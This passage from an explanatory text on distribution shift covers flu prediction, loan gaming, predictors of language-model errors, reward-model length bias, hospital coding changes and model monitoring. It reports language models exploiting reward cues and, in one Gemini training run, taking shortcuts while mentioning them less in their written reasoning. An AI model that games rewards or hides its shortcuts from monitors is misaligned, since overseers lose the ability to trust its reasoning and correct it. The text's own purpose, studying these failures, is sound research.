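| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 2.03 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Refitting reduced the error in every season shown, but in 2011–12 the refitted search model's error was still twice that of using last week's figure as the estimate. ARGO did better because it could shift weight between flu history and searches. At the start of the 2009 pandemic, the flu history pulled its estimate too low, and a week later it had moved some of the weight to searches. Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would still affect ARGO's accuracy, though they expect it to recover quickly.

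Google eventually took the same approach, introducing a model for the 2014–15 season that learned continuously from official data. Its previous model had been retrained but still overestimated the 2013–14 peak by about 30%. In August 2015, Google stopped running the public site and began supplying data to institutions that research infectious disease, according to its post *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015).

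Recalibration works only if the error lasts longer than the wait for the true outcome. If a news story doubles flu searches for a single week, the official figure arrives two weeks later, after searching has returned to normal. Halving the estimates then would turn a correct 2% into 1%. A hospital that predicts three-year survival, the outcome in the Boston study of laboratory orders, must wait three years to learn whether this year's predictions were right. If outcomes arrive almost at once, there is less need for a model. New York City's emergency departments already reported flu-like illness within about a day, as fast as Flu Trends and more accurately.

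### When people adapt to the model

Google's engineers changed the search engine without trying to influence Flu Trends. In other cases, people change a feature because a model uses it, a problem researchers call strategic classification. When loan applicants do this, the lender may not see the resulting defaults for years. Here the people the model judges are the ones who adapt, whereas in the pneumonia example the hospital's own decisions changed the patients' care.

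Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 400 of them hold a certificate in money management. In past data, 90% of holders repaid and 60% of the others did, because careful people tend to take the course. The bank decides to lend only to holders. A website then starts selling the certificate after a ten-minute quiz, and 300 typical applicants without one buy it. They are no more careful than before, so 60% of them, or 180, repay. Now 540 of the 700 holders repay, so the repayment rate falls from 90% to 77%. The applicants have changed P(certificate | carefulness), which makes the certificate weaker evidence that a holder will repay.

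In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) call this gaming and distinguish it from improvement, in which people change the outcome by changing one of its causes. They ask when a bank should use only causal features. In their model, a hidden variable such as family background affects both repayment and a non-causal feature such as education, while income affects repayment directly.

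They prove that a model using only causal features can make no errors under certain conditions. Suppose applicants with family support can repay if they earn at least $30,000, and applicants without it need $40,000. The bank cannot see who has support, so it lends only to people earning $40,000 or more. If everyone can raise their income by $10,000 and thinks a loan is worth the effort, everyone earning between $30,000 and $40,000 moves up to $40,000 and can then repay. Those who still earn less than $40,000 would have defaulted anyway. The rule still works if applicants become willing to make a greater effort. But if they can add only $5,000, the bank turns away some people with family support who would have repaid.

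The guarantee requires that income and background fully determine the outcome, and that background matters only within a limited range of incomes. For cases where chance also affects repayment, Góis and colleagues divide the avoidable error of a model trained before people adapt into two parts. One comes from information the model leaves out, and the other from associations that no longer hold. A model that uses only causal features has only the first kind of error, which has an upper limit. A model that also uses education has more information, but its second kind of error can grow without limit as applicants adapt. In simulations, the best model gave the non-causal feature less weight as people became willing to spend more on adapting, but the feature was still worth using when they would spend little.

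These results assume that the hidden variable does not affect the causal feature, which is doubtful for income. If a wealthy family helps people both earn more and repay loans, then income predicts repayment in past data partly because it reflects family wealth. A model that uses only income will therefore overestimate the chance of repayment for an applicant who reaches a high income by working night shifts and has no wealthy family.

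## Signals used to predict what a language model will do

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People who rely on a language model often want to predict whether its answers are correct, because they cannot check every answer by hand. Here the outcome Y is whether an answer is correct, and the features come from the language model itself.

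Some of these features come from the model's output. The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a confidence score. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the logarithm of 0.6, their geometric mean.

Other features come from inside the model. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of layers before it writes anything. These numbers are its internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them as features, often in the form

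P(answer is correct | activations) = σ(w · activations + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. Developers train the probe on questions with known answers and then use it on new ones. Like any other predictive model, it can learn associations that hold only for the prompts in its training data.

### Five tasks and the changes made to them

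*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares several predictors of whether a model's answer is correct, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In the PriceTag task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two limits. In indirect object identification, it must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. RAVEL tests factual knowledge, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction.

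The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect how to find the right answer, such as replacing dollars with lira, adding typing errors or translating the prompt. They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. Its accuracy on PriceTag fell from 96% to 91% with the new currency and to 80% with typing errors.

### Finding the variables that the model uses

The researchers began with a proposed algorithm for each task. For PriceTag, a model could check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answer yes if both are true. They then searched the model's activations for where it stores each intermediate result.

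Suppose one prompt asks whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10, and another asks the same about an $8 item. The model answers no to the first because $3 is below the lower limit. The researchers copy the part of the activations that seems to hold the result "above the lower limit" from the second prompt into the first. If they have found the right part, the model should now answer yes, because $3 is still below the upper limit. A search procedure adjusts which combination of activations to copy so that the answers change as the algorithm predicts in as many pairs of prompts as possible.

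Huang and colleagues call an internal variable causal if replacing it changes the model's answer in this way. Such a change is stronger evidence that the model relies on the variable than an accurate probe is, for the same reason that swapping the markers on two X-rays was stronger evidence than showing that a network could recognise the hospital.

Their most successful predictor, counterfactual simulation, uses the same operation. It takes the variable's value from a new prompt, copies it into several old prompts that the model answered correctly, and counts how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If it does so in nine of ten old prompts, the score is 0.9. The score estimates

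P(answer | V) = average over B of P(answer | V, B)

where V is the variable the model uses and B is everything else in the activations. The old prompts supply B, so an unfamiliar currency sign in the new prompt affects this calculation only if it has disturbed V.

The table shows AUROC for four of the tasks, on the original prompts and after one change. Half of the answers in each test set were wrong.

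| Task and change | Confidence in the first tokens | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect object, new language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

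On the original prompts, the probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of these four tasks. A developer who chose between them using held-out data would therefore have picked the probe for PriceTag, and the probe would have done much worse when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes the researchers tested.

As with the rarer disease in the test-order example, AUROC does not show what fraction of warnings are right. Suppose a predictor flags 80% of a language model's wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones. Then 14% of the flagged answers are wrong if the model is 96% accurate, and half are wrong if it is 80% accurate.

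### Information that is present but unused

Activations contain much information that does not affect the answer. Suppose a model compares a price with two limits, and is correct 95% of the time when the price is far from both and 60% when it is close to one. In the training prompts, one group of writers says "please" and tends to ask hard questions, so the price is close to a limit in 80% of the polite prompts and 10% of the others. The model's accuracy is then 67% on polite prompts and 92% on the rest. If the activations record whether the prompt contained "please", a probe can use that to predict errors, even though the word has no effect on how the model compares prices.

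Politeness is predictive because of who wrote the prompts. If new users are equally polite about easy and hard questions, a probe that uses only politeness has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A predictor based on whether the model has carried out the comparison can still work.

Huang and colleagues tested this idea by training probes on activations outside the variables they had identified. For indirect object identification, the AUROC of such a probe fell from 0.737 to 0.541 when the language changed. On RAVEL, it fell only from 0.859 to 0.837 when the worked examples in the prompt changed. Information the model doesn't use stops being predictive only if the change in prompts breaks its association with correctness, which not every change does.

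A probe can predict less well after a distribution shift even when it is trained on the variables that the model uses for the task. On PriceTag, such a probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency changed, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.856. A probable reason is that a probe can use anything in the activations it was trained on that happened to accompany correct answers, whereas counterfactual simulation runs the language model again and checks whether the variable still produces the right effect.

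The researchers found that variables in some early layers affect every answer but barely help predict which answers are correct. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always store the lower price limit correctly and go wrong only when comparing it with the price. Reading the stored limit would then not reveal the mistake, even though replacing it would change the answer.

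### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation needs a plausible algorithm for the task before anyone can search for the algorithm's variables. It also needs access to the model's activations, pairs of prompts for the search, and prompts the model is known to have answered correctly. It does not need examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare. Checking each new prompt against ten old ones takes roughly ten times the computation of generating the answer once.

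The version that performed best on PriceTag also needs a rule for extracting the answer from the model's text. A simpler version that uses only the first few tokens scored 0.624 after the currency change, no better than the confidence score. Some of the method's advantage therefore comes from prior knowledge of what a correct answer looks like.

Such knowledge is scarce outside simple tasks. Questions about law and algebra in MMLU share little except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers could base their algorithm only on that format. On the original MMLU prompts, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the confidence score. The search also assumes that each variable corresponds to a fixed set of directions in the activations, which may not hold for more complicated concepts. The evidence is weaker for tasks that researchers understand less well, such as drafting a business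 plan.

### Reward models and the length of an answer

When a request has no single right answer, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, usually so that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The features are properties of the answer, and the outcome is how people judge it.

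Length can at first be a useful feature for predicting whether an answer is good. Suppose half of the answers in the training data are good, and 70% of the good ones are long, compared with 30% of the bad ones. A long answer then has a 70% chance of being good, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.70. But a language model can make its answers longer without making them better. If training makes every answer long and half of them are still bad, a long answer has only a 50% chance of being good, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. Training on the reward model's scores changes the unstable mechanism, P(length | quality), much as loan applicants changed what a certificate meant once a bank relied on it.

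Length accounts for much of the apparent benefit of this kind of training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Formatting can also bias reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the possible sources of bias.

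Current training methods can still make answers longer than necessary. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that took length into account raised the model's score on the benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement didn't require longer answers.

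### An experiment that isolates length

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a reward model simple enough to inspect. It learned from example answers rather than human preferences, by distinguishing 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1 from those of the small, less capable model they were training. Its eight features were ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length. The examples were for two audiences, adults and children, and each audience had its own reward model.

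Both reward models gave longer answers higher scores. For the adult version, the published weights imply that lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that it counts as an example answer by about ten, ignoring interactions with other features. During training with fixed reward models, the small model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the example answers averaged 532.

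The reward models' AUROC for telling example answers from the small model's answers fell to 0.076, meaning that in about 92% of pairs they rated the small model's answer as more like an example answer than the real example. When the researchers instead refitted the reward models regularly on the small model's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUROC near 0.54. An AUROC near 0.5 is good here because the training is meant to make the two kinds of answer hard to tell apart.

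Another language model compared the quality of the trained model's answers with the original model's on 800 new prompts. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Length included | Length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Before this training began, the small model had already learned to imitate the example answers and won 79.0% of comparisons. Training against the fixed reward that included length therefore made it considerably worse. Leaving out length prevented the damage even though the reward stayed fixed, which is good evidence that length caused most of it. The judge was a language model, and such judges tend to favour long answers, so the true loss may be larger than the table shows. However, each figure appears to come from a single training run, so chance could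 account for the small gaps.

Refitting helped less when training started from the original model, without the imitation stage. With length included, the win rate was 67.0% for the fixed reward and 72.1% for the refitted one. Leaving length out raised both above 83%. Refitting can correct a shortcut that training has exposed, but in this case leaving the shortcut out worked better.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

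Developers can also subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this while training a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. They repeated each condition four times.

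The likely explanation is that a confident tone also earned a high score and became the easiest way to gain points once longer answers no longer scored higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of old answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem to another feature. The difference appears only in the answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward. The researchers also examined 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to tell the two apart.

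Collecting more preferences of the same kind does not stop a model from learning to favour length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons a model can learn this: preferred answers may be longer on average, or length may be correlated with qualities that people care about. Both are properties of the distribution the data comes from, so a larger sample will have them too.

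Moya and colleagues add ties to the model's training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a feature such as length. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so length does not help predict the winner. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they select the ties with the largest difference in score. These ties reduce reliance on such features about as much as a larger random selection does. The method still requires someone to know which feature to vary and be able to vary it without making the answer better or worse.

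### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning partly to find out whether a model is taking a shortcut, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The feature is a mention of a shortcut in the reasoning, and it is used to predict whether the model takes one.

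*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty changed how often the model mentions the shortcuts it takes, P(mention | shortcut), which links what it writes to what it does. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks and never mentions one that it does not take. If it leaves shortcuts unmentioned at the original rate, a task with no mention has a 1.2% chance of containing one. At the later rate, the chance is 3.9%. Someone who relied on the reasoning would see fewer warnings, and the absence of a warning would be weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut.

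*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. During the same training run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by that much, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with those the model didn't mention rising from 11 to 46 and those it mentioned falling only from 89 to 80. Counting words would therefore have suggested a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

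In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts. The affected run was small and was not part of any released model. Such a penalty may not always have a large effect. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI also accidentally graded written reasoning in training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor its models.

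## Finding the dependence before and after deployment

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that kept its intensive care records. The old system, CareVue, stored a patient's heart rate under the code 211, and the new one, MetaVision, stored it under 220045. The patients' physiology had not changed, but a model trained on the old codes no longer received their heart rates.

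*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured how model performance declined over time on 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. The models used a few demographic details and 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003 onwards, the researchers trained on all earlier years and tested on that year, once with the raw codes for these measurements and once after experts had grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts. For example, codes 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The table shows how far AUROC fell from the first test year to the worst later one.

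| Model | Raw codes | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network built to handle missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, accuracy dropped sharply in 2008. On another task, predicting which patients would stay longer than three days, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with concepts.

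The unstable mechanism is P(code | measurement), and the evidence that it caused the loss is unusually good. The change has a known date, and both versions of the test used the same patients in the same years. Removing the dependence on software codes eliminated most of the random forest's loss. The attribution isn't exact, because sorting the codes also cut the share of missing values from over 90% to 78%, which may have helped the models cope with other changes.

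With yearly retraining, GRU-D was the only model using raw codes that began to recover, and only after about two years of records in the new format. Automatic grouping, which matched the codes' descriptions to a medical dictionary, helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models.

### Why a random split hid the problem

Most researchers who use these records could not have seen the drop. The public version of the database, MIMIC-III, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so nobody can tell which patients came first. Researchers therefore split patients at random into training and test sets. Both sets contain records from before and after 2008, so the model trains on both codes, 211 and 220045, before anyone tests it. A hospital switching software in 2008 would have had no records with the new code to train a model on.

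Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the real years. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 over future years. With codes grouped into clinical concepts, it scored 0.86 on the random split and averaged 0.85 over future years. The random split therefore also understated the benefit of grouping the codes, which was 0.04 on that split but 0.09 over future years.

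### Tests before deployment

Splitting data by time is one of several ways to look for an unstable dependence. These methods test different things, so their results for the same model can conflict without any of them being wrong.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does accuracy fall in later years or at other sites? | Train on one period or site and test on another |
| Do the suspect features add information that the others lack? | Retrain without them |
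| How much could a model gain from the suspect features? | Train on them alone |
| Does this particular model use a feature? | Change that feature and hold the others fixed |
| Do similar cases have different outcomes elsewhere? | Compare outcomes for the same feature values |

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) split a later version of the Boston records by time. They used only stays recorded in MetaVision, so the 2008 change of codes could not affect their results. The AUROC of a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 still fell by 0.090 on patients from 2017–2019, which they estimated meant one more missed case per 11 patients with sepsis. AUROC fell less for death and for mechanical ventilation.

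A drop in performance on later patients can mislead because their outcomes may be harder to predict. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a new model on each later period. If a new model does as badly as the old one on the same patients, the old model's age is not the problem. Splitting the data by time also doesn't show which feature failed, and it covers only changes that have already happened.

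### Why removing a feature can understate reliance

Developers can test whether a group of features matters by retraining the model without it and comparing the two models' accuracy. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, calls this method leave-one-group-out. In the preregistered intensive care study, removing the features that reflect the intensity of care lowered AUROC by only 0.003.

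*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that, for a well-fitted model, a loss of accuracy in this test means that the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. This is a fact about the data, and the original model may still rely on a feature it does not need, as in the lactate example.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive formulas for the size of this gap in linear models. Suppose a model adds two features, each with variance 1 and weight 1. Developers can remove one feature and refit the model, or keep the model and shuffle that feature's values among the test cases. For this model, the formulas give the following increases in average squared error.

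| Correlation between the features | Remove one and refit | Shuffle one in the fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

In the first column of results, the increase in error is 1 − (correlation)², the share of the removed feature's variance that the other feature cannot predict. At a correlation of 0.99, removing a feature raises the error by only about 0.02. But if a hospital keeps the original model and a software update replaces one feature's values with unrelated values of the same spread, the error rises by 2.

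Removing all the correlated features at once gives a better answer, if developers know which ones they are. The formulas are only approximate for random forests, which divide importance among correlated features differently.

### What the suspect features can do alone

The opposite test trains a model on only the suspect features. In the same intensive care study, a model trained on the care features alone reached an AUROC of 0.660. A high score shows that the suspect features could serve as a shortcut, but a model trained on all the features may not rely on them.

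Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, showed the difference in an experiment with watermarks. They trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the data. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on each version and tested on all three.

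| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

On the images where dogs usually have the watermark, guessing "dog" whenever it appears gives an AUROC of 0.80. That figure is the same for every network being tested, so it can't show whether a particular network depends on the watermark. The network trained with the watermark on half the images of each animal doesn't depend on it, because it scores almost the same whichever animal's images have the watermark.

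### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

In the top row of the table, only the watermark moves and the animals stay the same, but the first network's AUROC falls from 0.923 to 0.790. This is direct evidence that the network relies on the watermark, like the evidence from swapping the markers on the Covid-19 X-rays.

How far the score falls depends on the change the tester makes. When Clark and colleagues removed the watermark from every picture, the same network scored 0.863. A cue scattered at random misleads the network by favouring some pictures over others, which a cue missing from every picture cannot do. A hospital that expects a test to disappear should therefore remove it from all the patient records used to check the model, and one that expects doctors to order the test less selectively should spread it more evenly across those records.

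In a table of patient data, testers usually shuffle one column among the patients. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) both describe how this can create combinations that never occur. For example, shuffling a pregnancy column would produce pregnant 80-year-old men. The model has learned nothing about such patients, so its errors on them may be a poor guide to its errors in a real hospital.

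Testers can avoid this by drawing the new value from patients who are similar in other respects. But if two features are almost perfectly correlated, patients who match on one have nearly the same value for the other, so the replacement changes little and the test again understates the model's reliance on the feature. Testers therefore have to choose between keeping the cases realistic and fully measuring what the model uses.

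### What attribution scores respond to

Attribution methods, such as the saliency maps used on the Covid-19 detectors, score each feature or pixel by its importance to a prediction. People often take a high score on a watermark or a marker as proof that the model has learned a shortcut. The main purpose of the watermark experiment was to test that inference.

Clark and colleagues applied five popular methods to all their networks and compared the average score inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole picture. When a watermark was present, the area scored about twice the average, even for networks trained without any watermarks. Across all the networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% or 3%.

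The scores often resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the network. The researchers also reversed the numbers that encode brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged. Some methods then gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more.

A high score on the watermark may correctly show that the watermark affects the network's calculation. A network may have to process a watermark to identify the animal underneath it, and the networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when one appeared. But the scores still didn't serve their purpose, because they barely differed between the network that lost 0.13 of AUROC when the watermark moved and the one that lost almost nothing. The experiment tested five methods on image networks, so it isn't evidence against the readable risk curves of the pneumonia model, where the curve is the calculation itself.

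### Comparing similar cases in two places

The remaining test compares P(Y | X) between environments. Researchers look for cases with similar features in both environments and check whether the outcomes, or the model's errors, differ.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, applied this idea to a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Their method looks for subgroups with a large loss and then for features that could account for it. It flagged the number of emergency visits for changes in both its distribution and its relationship to readmission. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss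 in any subgroup.

The method only narrows the search. It keeps any feature that the data cannot rule out as a possible explanation, so with few patients it may keep many wrong ones. In this case, somebody still had to inspect how each hospital counted visits.

Comparing model errors can also make new inputs look like a changed relationship. Suppose a model trained on patients under 60 extends its risk curve in a straight line to patients of 80, whose real risk is far higher than the line predicts. At a hospital with many 80-year-olds, the model will make large errors, and P(Y | X) will appear to have changed even if risk at each age is the same everywhere. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) identifies this flaw in methods that judge how similar two environments are by testing one environment's model in the other.

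A variable missing from the data can also cause a real change in P(Y | X). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that such changes are common in tabular data and suggests missing variables as a reason. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deliberately produced such a change by leaving education out of a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict who has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

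### Dividing a loss into two parts

Cai and colleagues derive a way to split a loss of accuracy into a part from changed inputs and a part from changed P(Y | X). Singh and colleagues use a simpler version. When the features sort cases into groups, it is

new error − old error = sum of (new share − old share) × old error rate + sum of new share × (new error rate − old error rate)

Each sum runs over the groups, and a group's share is the fraction of cases that fall in it. The first sum is the effect of changed inputs, and the second is the effect of changed P(Y | X).

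Suppose a model's only feature is whether a patient is younger or older, and it predicts readmission for every older patient and no younger ones. At the first hospital, 70% of older patients and 10% of younger patients are readmitted, so the model is wrong for 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. At the second hospital, 58% and 12% are readmitted, so the error rates are 42% and 12%. Older patients make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and half of the second's.

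The total error rises from 14% to 27%. If the mix of patients had changed but the error rate at each age had not, the total would have been 20%. The new mix therefore accounts for 6 points of the increase, and changed outcomes at a given age account for the other 7.

These figures depend on the order of the steps. If the outcomes change first, while the mix of cases is still the first hospital's, they account for only 4 points, and the new mix accounts for 9. Cai and colleagues make the comparison on a third mix, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both places.

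| Mix of patients used to compare outcomes | Points from changed inputs | Points from changed P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| First hospital | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Shared by both | 7.8 | 5.2 |

The shared mix is practical because it leaves out kinds of patients that only one hospital has, whose outcomes can't be compared between hospitals. To estimate the mix from many features, the researchers train a second model to guess which place each case came from. They give more weight to cases whose origin is hard to guess, then compare the first model's errors between places on the weighted data.

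Dividing the loss between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y | X) can help identify a remedy. For the model without education, the method attributed much of the loss to changes in P(Y | X), which is a reason to look for a missing variable or collect outcomes in Maryland. Another employment model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy on the general population was 66%. The method attributed that loss mainly to changes in the inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%.

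A difference in P(Y | X) does not identify the mechanism behind it. In the Maryland example, education could affect employment in the same way in both states, and P(Y | X) would still differ because more people in Maryland are well educated. A change in how employers hire could produce a difference of the same size.

### Alarms on inputs and alarms on accuracy

After deployment, staff can monitor a model's input features or the accuracy of its predictions. Monitoring inputs can trigger an alarm immediately because it doesn't require outcomes. Accuracy can't be measured until outcomes are known, but it is what people care about.

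The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has run a monitor of the first kind on a model that predicts which patients need palliative care (care that relieves the symptoms of serious illness). The monitor compares the last two weeks of 126 features, and of the model's predictions, with the training data. Staff check it twice a week and prioritize the features that matter most to the model (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024, *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*).

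The team noticed that troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were gradually becoming rarer in the data. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was absent from the training data. Staff linked the new code to the old feature, the same repair that Nestor and colleagues made by grouping codes. They could tell that the model was missing real test results without waiting for outcomes.

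Most changes in inputs are harder to interpret. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* notes that an alarm may mean that the data have changed measurably, that information the model uses has changed, or that the model has become less accurate. With 40,000 patients in each period and a standard deviation of 15 years, a rise of half a year in average age is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not matter. With 100 patients in each period, a rise of four years could go undetected.

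A model can also fail without setting off an input alarm. The shortage of blood thinners in the stroke example would not set one off, because just as many patients as before have an irregular heartbeat. Monitoring accuracy can also miss a change in inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which examined the arrival of Covid-19 in chest X-rays, found that monitoring performance alone was a poor way to detect that the images had changed. It also found that how well input alarms worked depended heavily on the number of images.

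### Whether changes in inputs foretell changes in accuracy

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether measures of change in the data could give early warning of changes in accuracy. The study used 239,246 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV between 2008 and 2019 to predict death in hospital from patients' characteristics and broad categories of diagnoses and procedures.

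In one study, researchers first measured how much the feature distributions differed between each pair of years, without using a model, and grouped similar years together. They then trained a model on each year, tested it on every year, and grouped the years again by the pattern of scores. The feature distributions split the years into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, while the share of deaths that a random forest correctly predicted split them into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. For nearly every accuracy measure and model, the two groupings matched more closely than chance would explain, with p-values of about 0.02 or 0.03.

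The break coincides with the American switch from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which has about five times as many codes. The break remained even though the researchers had merged the codes of both systems into common categories. Merging worked less well here than in the study of the 2008 software change, perhaps because these categories were much broader and some codes moved between them.

The study is weak evidence that input measures can predict a loss, because it contains effectively one large change and its statistical test treats the 12 years as independent. Under that test, two series that each break once will often appear related even if the breaks have nothing to do with each other. For example, if one breaks after the fifth year and the other after the seventh, the p-value is 0.03. The admission years are also accurate only to within a year, although the main conclusions held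 when the researchers used the original three-year periods.

The analysis was also retrospective. The researchers grouped the years using data from the whole period, but a hospital in 2015 would have had to detect the break from the first few months of new codes. A stronger test would cover many separate changes, including harmless ones, and record whether an input alarm fired for each before anyone measured accuracy.

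### Outcomes that arrive late or change with treatment

A model that predicts readmission within 30 days cannot be fully scored on today's patients until 30 days have passed. If staff score it earlier using only patients whose outcomes are known, the sample will at first contain only readmissions. This is because a patient who returns on day three is counted as readmitted immediately, while a patient who stays well cannot be counted as not readmitted until day 30.

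Treatment is a harder problem than delay, because acting on a prediction can stop it from coming true. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of readmission, where a hospital may call high-risk patients after they go home and prevent the return the model predicted.

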